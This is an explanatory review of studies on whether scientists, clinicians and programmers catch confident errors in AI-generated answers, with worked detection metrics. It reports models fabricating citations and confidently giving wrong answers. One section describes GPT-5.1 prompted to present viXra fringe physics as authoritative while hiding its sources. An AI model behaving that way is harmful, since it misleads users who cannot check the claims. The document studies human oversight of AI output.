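# Do Scientific Experts Catch Confident Errors in AI-Generated Answers?

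## What counts as a confident error and how detection is measured

A confident error is a wrong answer that shows no sign of doubt and usually comes with an explanation that reads well. Physicists, chemists and biologists now put technical questions to language models, which tend to answer in clear, assured prose whether they are right or wrong. Often the only check on a confident error is a person who reads the answer and decides whether to believe it.

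*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) gives a short example: "mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration". All three technical terms are real and belong together, but mitochondria produce ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and the process consumes glucose. A reader who knows which way the reaction runs will reject the sentence at once, but remembering only that the three terms appear in the same textbook chapter gives no reason to doubt it.

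Errors at research level work the same way, but far fewer people know the fact that exposes them. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) drawn from recent science olympiads, includes a problem on identifying the key intermediates (compounds that form and disappear during the reaction) in a chemical rearrangement. Google's Gemini described a believable type of reaction mechanism but got the structures wrong, and scored 0 out of 6. General knowledge of organic chemistry would have made the answer seem more credible, so a marker needed the correct structures to reject it.

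In physics, the kinds of errors change as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) classifies models' wrong answers to problems in quantum field theory. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger ones usually applied the right physics but miscalculated, substituted a familiar textbook result for the correct one, or worked out a different quantity from the one requested. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a problem on which three attempts ended with an extra minus sign, which the model had taken from a paper about a related quantity. To catch that error, a reader has to know that the two results differ in sign or redo the calculation. A specialist might spot the wrong physics while skimming, but a single wrong sign in an otherwise sound derivation is probably much harder to see.

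Confidence here refers to the wording of the answer, not to the probabilities the model computes internally. An answer that ends by warning that the sign needs checking is not a confident error, even if the sign is wrong. Answers can also be partly wrong. On a problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, again in *ScienceArena*, OpenAI's GPT-5 got the theory right but used the wrong point on the right curve, and it earned 0.3 of the 0.5 marks. Whether a reviewer who accepts that answer has missed an error depends on how the study classifies partly correct answers.

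A reviewer is anyone a study asks to judge whether an answer is right, such as a professor, a student or a member of the public. A domain expert is someone with doctoral-level training or long research experience in the question's field, so a particle physicist who marks a biochemistry answer is a reviewer but not a domain expert.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In some studies, people judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Being good at this doesn't necessarily make someone good at finding errors, since both people and machines write true and false sentences. The *ReFACT* test answers, for example, are posts that people wrote on a science forum, in which the researchers had a language model change a term or reverse a claim. A reader who recognised the human style of such a post would be largely right about its origin but still wouldn't know whether it was true.

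Other studies ask people which of two answers is better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs several such comparisons, which it lists on its page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In one, people vote between interactive 3D scenes without knowing which model built which, and the firm turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. This method works well for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a given answer is correct, because one answer wins even when both are right or both are wrong.

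Detection means judging whether an answer is true. A scientist who consults a model usually sees one answer, with no warning that anything is wrong with it. Experiment participants who see two answers and are told that exactly one contains an error have much more information than that scientist.

Results can differ between task formats even when both test judgments of truth. Wang and colleagues had language models judge answers one at a time, then pick the false answer from a pair. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 67% on single answers to 60% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 65% to 71%. These are older models and no people took the test, so the figures are weak evidence about scientists, but they are a reason to be careful about applying a score from one format to the other.

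### Hit rate, false alarms, residual error and AUC

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer reads all 100 answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer marks as wrong (12 of 20, or 60%). The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer marks as wrong (8 of 80, or 10%). Residual error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong (8 of 80, or 10%). The two 10% figures match by coincidence, since the 80 right answers and the 80 accepted answers are different sets.

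A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every answer catches every error but is of no use. Accuracy can also make a reviewer look better than they are. The reviewer in the example judges 84 of 100 answers correctly, but someone who accepted all 100 without reading them would get 80 right. Residual error matters most to people who will rely on the accepted answers. In the example, review reduces it from 20% to 10%. It depends on the model as well as the reviewer, since the same reviewer leaves fewer errors when there are fewer to begin with.

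All three numbers depend on how suspicious the reviewer is. A wary reviewer rejects more answers, and so has more hits and more false alarms, than an equally knowledgeable but more trusting one. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination without this dependence. The reviewer rates how likely each answer is to be right, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

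The example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the reviewer says only "accept" or "reject", the right answer ranks higher in 72 × 12 = 864 pairs, lower in 8 × 8 = 64, and ties in the other 672. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. Ratings on a finer scale would break the ties, and the same accepted and rejected answers could then give an AUC anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96. Ratings are therefore a better measure of discrimination than accept-or-reject verdicts.

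None of these measures shows whether the reviewer found the mistake. A reviewer can reject a wrong answer because of a phrase that was correct, and the study will still count a hit. Models do something similar. Wang and colleagues gave them answers that contained a false term and asked them to mark it. GPT-4o succeeded less than half the time, and across the models about 61% of the wrong markings fell on text unrelated to the error. Requiring reviewers to point to the mistake is stricter than accepting any rejection, and will usually produce a lower hit rate.

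### Where the truth comes from

Someone must label each answer right or wrong, independently of the reviewers, before any of these measures can be calculated. For research-level questions, the people best able to do this are domain experts, who are also the group being tested.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), domain experts marked AI answers from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine structure constant, the number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. A 10 meant that the relevant expert judged the answer correct. Two experts gave slightly different marks but agreed on which answers were embarrassingly bad. This is a reasonable way to grade models, but it cannot show how good experts are at catching errors, because an error they all overlook is recorded as a correct answer.

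Errors missed in the sorting can change the results substantially. Suppose that 5 more of the 80 accepted answers in the example are wrong, but nobody who sorted them could tell. The true hit rate is then 48% (12 of 25) rather than the reported 60%, and the true residual error is about 16% (13 of 80) rather than the reported 10%.

Mistakes in the answer key, the set of answers that a benchmark treats as correct, can also make reviewers look worse than they are. If the key is wrong on 4 of the 8 "wrong" answers that the reviewer accepted, the reviewer was right about those 4, and excluding them raises the hit rate to 12 of 16, or 75%. Faulty keys are not rare. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts re-examined 98 apparent model errors and traced 86 of them to the benchmark itself.

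Researchers can get around the problem by planting the errors. Wang and colleagues took highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had a language model reverse a claim or swap a term, for example "RNA" for "DNA". If the original answer was right, the researchers know that the altered one is wrong and where the error is. People still had to check that each alteration was coherent, false and correctly marked, and in the final batch only 58% of the reversals and 57% of the swaps passed. Three annotators who checked the same 100 items agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At a similar pass rate, they would agree on roughly half the items by chance. Some of the disagreement may have been about coherence or marking instead of truth, but it arose even though the answers were written for a general audience and the changed words were already pointed out.

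Another weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the errors models make unaided. A swapped noun, for example, is quite different from a derivation that arrives at the wrong quantity. A measurement, a repeated calculation or a computer-checked proof gives a firmer standard of correctness, and a published source is enough for settled facts. Many of the questions researchers would most want a second opinion on have none of these yet.

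### How often current models guess

The number of confident errors that reach a reviewer depends partly on whether a model admits that it does not know. Artificial Analysis tests this with a set of short factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the design. The model has no search tool and no documents. The prompt asks for the answer alone, without an explanation, and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

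hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. It varies widely among leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 50%. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort setting.

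The rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and has a net score of 54, so it answers about 4% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, which together imply that it answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Leaving partly right answers aside, a reviewer who saw only the questions each model chose to answer would find about one in fifteen answers wrong from Carbon and about one in five from Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also gives more correct answers, so a reader who can tell correct answers from wrong ones might still prefer it.

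These figures apply to a hard set of questions, so readers can infer little from them about everyday use. They also can't be compared with those of 2025, when Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model is given each question once.

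Calling a wrong answer "guessing" is an interpretation, because a model that repeats a false date it has learned gets the same mark as one that makes a date up. The questions test recall across six broad areas, only one of which covers science, engineering and mathematics, so the rate does not measure how often a model makes mistakes in a long derivation. The answers also lack a rationale, the written explanation that a reviewer would normally assess. In the design that Jackson and colleagues describe, another language model grades the answers, so no reviewer has to decide whether to believe them. A rate of 59% therefore does not show whether experts would catch all, some or none of the wrong answers.

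## Scientists marking answers in their own field

Ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia read a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. Without guidance on what to look for, all ten noticed that the model had misread their work, but only one noticed that it had also invented citation details, such as authors' names and page numbers. Eight noticed the invented details in the second part of the session, when they had a list of error types.

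### What authors notice in answers about their own papers

The study in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) had two stages. In the first, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the model's answers. They sorted the comments into 20 types of error with a third scientist, a model developer and a specialist in human-computer interaction. The scientists and the developer did not always notice the same errors. In an answer about the first tests of a microphone array, a scientist and the developer both noted that important information was missing, but only the scientist saw that the answer also got the sequence of tests wrong.

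The ten Langley scientists joined the study at its second stage. They had between 10 and 45 years of research experience, in fields such as aeroacoustics, materials science and safety-critical systems. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three that covered all of them. They saw the answers for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud as they read. They commented freely at first, then worked through 34 questions that the researchers had drawn from the list of error types. The table gives some of the results.

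| Type of error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts counted in the prompted part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread the content of a paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
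| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

According to the note under the original table, the last column gives the number of experts who identified each error in the prompted part. It is unclear from the note whether experts who had already mentioned an error could be counted again. They probably weren't, since ten experts noticed misread content in the first part and none are counted for it in the second, and no row adds up to more than ten. If so, nine of the ten experts eventually found invented citation details, eight of them only with the list. However, the text of the paper names only five experts who found them with the list, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, most of the experts who eventually found this error missed it at first.

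One scientist noticed a faulty citation unprompted, but partly by luck, because it contained mistakes in the scientist's own name. Only one of the ten set out to check citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the others didn't know that models invent citations, and that checking takes time. Misreadings are also easier for authors to notice than citation errors, because authors remember what their papers claim but rarely remember details like page ranges. All the experts compared answers with their papers, but they did so to check numbers, figures and equations.

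Some of the errors the experts caught would have got past most other readers. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the model described an element that changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that these are all different processes, and that a diffractive optic works by diffraction. The same expert asked how such optics are made and got an account of their properties and uses. The expert said that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked". Such an answer contains no false statement for a reviewer to catch, which may be why only one expert reported this problem unprompted.

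The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that Mistral released in 2023. It ran on the researchers' own hardware and was given only about 60 sentences retrieved from the papers. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, and a larger share of them would be subtle, such as a wrong sign in a sound derivation. The finding that all ten experts noticed misread content may therefore overstate how well experts catch errors from better models. Also, not every error was a confident one. The model's answers sometimes said that a paper did not contain a result that it did contain, and two experts praised the answers for stating what the model couldn't do.

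The study doesn't report what share of the errors the experts caught, and nobody recorded every error in the 120 answers. It counts experts rather than errors, so a scientist who noticed one misreading and missed five would count the same as one who caught all six. The prompted part also always came second, so some of the extra errors found may be due to a second look rather than the prompting list, which the experts found tiring. Separating the two effects would require a comparison group.

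### Omissions and unsettled questions

One of the Langley scientists worried about answers that ignore a whole section of a paper, because only someone who had read the paper closely would notice. The problem is worse when an answer covers a whole literature, because a reviewer has to know what thousands of papers contain to see what was left out.

High-temperature superconductors carry electric current without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory of superconductivity cannot explain. The best known are the cuprates, a family of copper-oxide ceramics. Physicists have studied them since 1986 and still do not agree on why they superconduct. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues assembled a panel of 12 specialists, who wrote 67 questions about the cuprates. The team put the questions to six AI systems in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity,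 Claude and Gemini were general products that could search the web. The other two were Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built to show figures from papers alongside its text. Both drew on a library of 1,726 experimental papers, which the team had collected from the references of review articles that the experts recommended and from a few recent additions.

Nine experts marked the text of the answers, each taking a share of the questions, and two marked the images. They gave separate marks of 0 (bad), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (good) for whether an answer presented competing views, covered the known experimental facts, was concise and rested on sound evidence, and whether its images were relevant. To keep the comparison fair, the team used a mark only if the same expert had marked all the systems on that question and criterion. The experts did not know which system had written which answer,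 which mattered because several of the researchers work at Google. The masking was probably incomplete, though, since only two of the systems regularly returned images.

NotebookLM scored higher than the four web-based products for balance, coverage and evidence, and slightly higher for conciseness. The team's own system trailed NotebookLM on text but found more relevant images than Perplexity, which tended to return sketches and artistic renderings. The experts were surprised by how competent the answers were overall. For instance, all six systems gave satisfactory figures when asked at what chemical composition a certain change in electronic structure occurs in one cuprate.

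The systems did worse on questions that required an overview of the field. One question asked for the evidence that a quantum critical point, a phase transition at absolute zero, shapes the behaviour of the cuprates. The panel expected ten lines of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. Some of the papers the systems missed were in the library but did not use the words "quantum critical point". The experts concluded that the systems were matching words and failing to recognise, as a physicist would, when two experiments were relevant to the same idea.

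Another answer cited early evidence for one type of electron pairing but left out later work, also in the library, that had revised it. Checking the citation would only have reassured a reader, because the early papers do report that evidence. The experts also objected to irrelevant references, popular articles used as sources, and speculation presented as consensus. They described the answers' tone as authoritative and thought even subtle inaccuracies could mislead non-specialists.

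None of the criteria counts false statements. An answer could lose marks for coverage because it omitted an experiment, while a false sentence in an otherwise thorough answer might not lower its marks. The marks rank the systems but do not show how many confident errors the answers contained or how many the panel noticed. The ranking is also out of date. Guo and colleagues say that newer models handle text better, although they still saw little progress in finding and interpreting figures.

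In a field without consensus, specialists may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), a separate group led from MIT, tried to map that disagreement. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity from 0 to 5 for their support for each of nine proposed mechanisms. The experts' role was to refine the list of mechanisms and prepare 25 worked examples for the model. The team tested the ratings on a sample of 50 papers by rewording the instructions, changing the model's settings and swapping in other models. The overall pattern held, with the largest differences between one model and another. The team also found that many patterns agreed with what specialists already believed.

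Neither test can replace experts who read the papers and mark the ratings. A model that misread one kind of paper the same way every time would still look stable. Agreement with established belief is reassuring about the broad picture, but specialists are least likely to question errors that fit what they expect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that complete consensus was hard to reach even among themselves. When specialists disagree like this, whether they mark an answer wrong depends partly on which side they take.

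Scientists may also overlook a weak answer when the question is unsettled. When ChatGPT was new, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, asked 198 people at Delft University of Technology, nearly all faculty, for three questions each: one at bachelor's level, one at master's level and one open research question. Participants then marked ChatGPT's answers to their own questions. Scientific correctness averaged 3.76 out of 5 at bachelor's level, 3.35 at master's level and 3.43 for the research questions. They judged 82 of the research answers "mostly correct" and only 12 "completely incorrect".

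The ChatGPT of early 2023 is unlikely to have been better at open research problems than at master's coursework. The difference of 0.08 may be chance, or it may arise because errors in coursework answers are easier to spot. A lecturer who sets a coursework question knows the answer and can see where the model departs from it. A marker has much less to contradict in a vague, sensible-sounding reply to a question that nobody has answered.

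### How specialists reject fringe physics

Specialists find it much easier to reject an answer that is far from anything their field accepts. *Large language models eroding science understanding* describes two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that were altered, without retraining, to produce such answers. Each version received ten papers from viXra, a site that hosts "alternative" physics, with instructions to treat them as authoritative, avoid comparing them with mainstream work and leave out references that would lead back to the site. One version answered five questions about the fine structure constant, and the other answered six about gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that accelerating masses produce. The ordinary GPT-5.1 answered all eleven.

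The two physicists who marked the answers gave the ordinary model between 6 and 10 out of 10, while the altered versions' marks clustered between 0 and 2. When asked whether the fine structure constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a number from the physics of crystals, the ordinary model answered that no relationship is known. The altered model answered yes and referred to an exact formula. The answers on gravitational waves were less obviously strange. The altered model correctly answered that the LIGO observatory has detected the waves, but added that the signals are not ripples in spacetime. The authors who are not physicists admit that they could not have told the altered answers from the ordinary ones without help.

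The two physicists agreed on the bad answers but sometimes differed on the good ones. When the ordinary model discussed whether a deeper law might explain the fine structure constant, one physicist scored its answer 6 and the other 10. Both scored the altered model's answer 1. If specialists can differ by four points on a largely correct answer, they may well disagree about whether it contains an error.

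The paper explains the specialists' advantage in sociological terms. Many viXra authors have scientific qualifications and write in the usual style of physics papers, so neither credentials nor presentation shows that their work is fringe. The paper argues that professional scientists learn what to read and what to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues. Because they know whose work the community trusts, they can dismiss a fringe claim without going through its derivation. A language model has only the text. It usually gives the mainstream answer because mainstream physics takes up more of the internet, but a short set of instructions was enough to change that.

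The sociologist Harry Collins, who conceived of the project, is not a physicist, but 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers have taught him to spot errors in their field. He asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the answers mentioned this. None mentioned that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy system, because the signal's frequency would be too low for the library of waveforms that LIGO uses to work out masses.

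However, the marking exercise does not test this explanation. The two physicists were co-authors who chose the viXra papers and wrote the questions, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide which model gave which answer. They knew roughly what the altered models would say. A proper test would include physicists from other specialities, who have the general training but not the contacts. They might mark these answers just as well, because a textbook is probably enough to reject most of them.

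The explanation is also hard to apply to AI, because knowing whom to trust helps a scientist judge a source, and the altered models concealed their sources. A specialist who would dismiss a viXra paper because of where it appeared has to reject the same claim on its content when a chatbot makes it. That is easy when the claim is a formula linking a physical constant to the golden ratio. But when an answer follows mainstream physics except for one wrong sign, the specialist's knowledge of the community doesn't help to find the error.

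### What marks and votes reward

Most expert ratings of AI answers do not separate accuracy from other qualities. For *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 specialists in green chemistry and related fields to mark five models' answers to ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural waste. The specialists did not know which model had written each answer. Each mark out of ten combined accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity. The models' averages ranged from 7.15 to 8.41, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. The clearest failure the paper describes is a GPT-4o answer that summarised the literature when the question asked for a specific case.

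The specialists had a better opinion of AI after the exercise. The number who called it extremely useful rose from two to four of the 16, and more of them planned to use it. Their opinion may have improved because the answers were good, or just as easily because they were clear and detailed, and there is no way to tell which without a count of errors.

Experts can judge language and content separately, to some extent, when the marking form has a score for each. The Delft academics gave ChatGPT's English an average of 4.17 out of 5, well above their marks for correctness, though they may still have marked the content too generously.

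Votes between pairs of answers provide larger samples. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. The platform retrieves relevant passages from papers and gives them to two randomly chosen models, which each write an answer with citations. The researcher votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The 102 researchers who voted in the first phase each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The platform has since opened to the public, and it had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026.

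Both answers in each pair come from AI, so the votes cannot show whether researchers prefer AI to human experts. Voters rejected both answers in 587 cases (2.8%). This figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because a wrong answer can still win its pair and voters can reject two accurate answers that are too vague to be useful.

The votes are fairly consistent. When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time, and experts who voted again after at least two weeks repeated their own choice 94% of the time. But this consistency may not reflect accuracy, because two people who both like detailed answers will also agree. Three of the paper's authors also checked 150 votes from the public. They felt they knew the subject well enough to judge 133 of them, and found 12 of those (9%) that most reviewers would probably dispute.

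To find out what sways voters, Zhao and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which converts differences between two answers into a probability that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γd))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two AI models, d is the difference between the answers in a feature such as length, and γ is how strongly votes follow that feature. For length, γ was 0.141, which means that if the two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the scale used in the analysis wins about 53.5% of the time. On Search Arena, a platform for general users, the comparable γ was 0.33, which corresponds to about 58%. The researchers also paid little attention to the number of citations, for which γ was 0.039.

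Whether the citations supported the text mattered more. Voters favoured supporting citations (0.155) and marked down irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154), while Search Arena's users rewarded both kinds almost equally (0.29 and 0.27). The researchers' votes here are the best sign in any of these rating exercises that their preferences follow something close to correctness.

This evidence is indirect, because a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, decided which citations were supporting, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. A citation can also support a claim that the field has since abandoned, as in the answer about electron pairing. The result need not conflict with the Langley study, where almost nobody checked citations. A specialist can often tell from a title that a paper has nothing to do with the claim beside it, but can't recognize a wrong page number without looking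 it up.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at 200 votes, mostly in engineering, that compared OpenAI's o3, then the top-ranked model, with its strongest rivals. The advantages of o3 were fuller explanations of the cited papers, more precise terminology, clearer structure and wider coverage. Although correct answers often have these qualities, an answer with all of them can still be confidently wrong.

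*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a system of the same name that searches 45 million papers and writes answers with citations. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with 108 written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had more than three years' experience in their fields and had spent about an hour on each answer. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 51% of the time when it ran on a small model trained for the purpose and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system only about 32% of the time.

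Smooth prose alone cannot explain these preferences, because GPT-4o wrote both the answers that won 70% of comparisons with the search system and those that won 32% without it. The search system changed what the answers contained. Asai and colleagues attribute the higher rate to better coverage and organisation, and the lower rate to thin coverage. In their separate tests, GPT-4o without the search system also fabricated citations in 78% to 90% of cases, yet the scientists still preferred its answers to those of human experts nearly a third of the time.

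Coverage is hard to separate from length. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, which covers the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 words in one configuration and 706 in the other, against 424 for the human answers. A longer answer has room for more relevant studies and also for more mistakes. The scientists may have wanted the extra information or may have taken length as a sign of thoroughness, and only an experiment that changes the length while keeping the content fixed can separate the two. Either way, an answer can be more helpful than one a junior researcher wrote in an hour and still be wrong. Asai and colleagues caution, according to a Nature Asia summary (2026), that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

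### Estimating the errors that nobody marks

When specialists mark AI-generated answers, they list the errors they noticed. These lists show that scientists readily spot misreadings of their own results and that a panel with decades of experience in a field can spot what an answer omits. To calculate the share of errors that specialists catch, researchers also need to know how many they missed.

A method that ecologists use to count animals could estimate how many errors two markers both miss when they work separately. Suppose they read the same answers, and the first finds 12 genuine errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second marker has caught half of the first marker's 12. If that marker catches half of all errors, finding 10 implies a total of 20. Together the markers found 16 different errors, so both missed about 4.

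The studies of marking were not designed for this calculation. At Langley, each scientist was the only expert to judge the answers about their papers. The superconductivity panel marked answers on broad criteria. In SciArena, the second experts repeated the votes but did not list mistakes.

Even with two complete lists, the estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that one marker's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. Two specialists with the same training will tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same well-disguised ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the calculation overstate the share of errors they found. If neither specialist checks the citations, the estimate will leave out any invented ones.

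## Experiments that test whether trained readers notice a wrong answer

Long before chatbots were in use, medical journals tested their own reviewers with a known number of planted errors. More recent experiments have given AI-generated answers to doctors, programmers and physics students.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned a median of two errors each and a mean of about two, or roughly 25% of the errors inserted. Nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none.

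If every reviewer had had the same one-in-four chance of catching each of the eight errors, about 10% would have found none (0.75 to the power of 8). The actual figure was higher, so some reviewers were probably much less careful or knowledgeable than others. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study did about as well as those who knew.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 of the journal's reviewers, some of whom received training. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that each of three papers contained nine major and five minor errors, that 418 to 522 reviewers read each paper, and that they found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of trained reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their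 ability to detect errors.

These hit rates may underestimate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. But readers have more chances to become suspicious of a paper with eight errors than of an AI-generated answer that is sound except for a wrong sign, and 84% of Godlee's reviewers caught at least one error. The figures also leave out false alarms, so the reviewers who found the most errors may just have been the most critical.

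### Clinicians with half an hour and the internet

Peer reviewers are busy and usually unpaid, so haste could explain much of what they miss. The clinicians in an experiment in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had more time. The researchers took 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and had a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write a long answer to each. They chose questions that were hard for the model. According to the answer key, it got 255 wrong (80%) and 64 right, about the same as random guessing with five options per question.

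Two clinicians answered each question and assessed the model's reasoning. They could read the model's answer and search the web, but they did not have the answer key. The researchers had left out questions whose answers appeared on the first page of a Google search. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. One, a hospital doctor in training, answered all 319. Nine others, mostly general practitioners in the UK, shared the second set of answers.

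The first clinician agreed with the key on 52% of the questions. The other nine ranged from 51% to 59%.

For the first 149 questions, the clinicians did not know that the selection was unusual. For the last 170, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of such questions right.

| | First 149 questions, before the warning | Last 170 questions, after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
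| First clinician agreed with the model | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| First clinician agreed with the key | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Other clinicians agreed with the model | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Other clinicians agreed with the key | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The first clinician became more sceptical and more accurate after the warning, but the warning may not be the cause, because the two columns cover different questions. The other clinicians did no better on the later questions, which suggests the later questions were not easier. However, their two columns may come from different doctors, since each of the nine answered only 34 to 70 questions. Even with the warning, the clinicians chose the model's option more than half the time, although it matched the answer key only a fifth of the time.

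Recchia and colleagues don't give a hit rate for the clinicians, but their percentages confine it to a narrow range if rejecting an answer means choosing a different option. The first clinician chose the model's option on 201 questions and the key's option on 166. Let x be the number of right answers from the model that this clinician accepted. Then:

- The clinician accepted 201 − x wrong answers.
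- On another 166 − x questions, the model was wrong and the clinician was right.
- These two groups do not overlap, and the model was wrong on only 255 questions, so (201 − x) + (166 − x) ≤ 255, which means that x is at least 56.
- The model gave only 64 right answers, so x is at most 64.

The clinician therefore accepted between 137 and 145 of the 255 wrong answers and caught 43% to 46%. By the same calculation, the other clinicians caught 50% to 58%. These rates are well above those of the BMJ's reviewers, as one would expect when someone spends half an hour on a single question, but about half of the wrong answers still got through.

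Of the first clinician's 153 answers that differed from the key, at least 137 matched the option that the model had chosen. Random mistakes would have matched it much less often, because each question had four wrong options. The model's argument may have persuaded the clinician, or the clinician may have found the same wrong option plausible without it. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a group of clinicians who answered the questions without seeing the model's output.

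A third possibility is that the key was wrong. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer, and Recchia and colleagues labelled these questions unreliable. The key follows American practice, while most of the clinicians trained or worked in the UK. If the clinicians had disagreed with the key independently of each other, both would have done so on about 71 questions. The extra 26 or so could come from errors in the key, differences between American and UK practice, or questions that were hard for everyone.

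Errors in the key can't explain all the disagreement. Even if the key was wrong on all 97 questions and the clinicians made no mistakes on them, the first clinician disagreed with the key on 56 of the other 222 (25%) and the others did on 50 (23%). Each time, another clinician had agreed with the key. These rates are almost certainly too generous to the clinicians, since they exclude every question that both clinicians got wrong. Their real error rate on these questions is probably between a quarter and a half.

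*FindTheFlaws* also contains a test without an answer key. A surgical resident and a general practitioner read 2,383 sentences from arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about surgical cases, and marked any that were illogical, untrue or misleading. They worked independently on most of the cases. Both marked 598 sentences, and only one marked another 479, so 44% of the marked sentences had seemed acceptable to one of the two doctors. Some of the objections may have been unfounded, and "misleading" is partly a matter of opinion, but the overlap is modest for two readers who knew to look for flaws.

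Programmers did much better. Recchia and colleagues collected 650 short competition programs, half of them correct and half with a bug that GPT-4 had introduced. They kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to find when asked to check the code. Two people with programming expertise judged each program, and both agreed with the researchers' label on all but 32. Even if all 32 had bugs, both reviewers of a program caught the bug at least 90% of the time.

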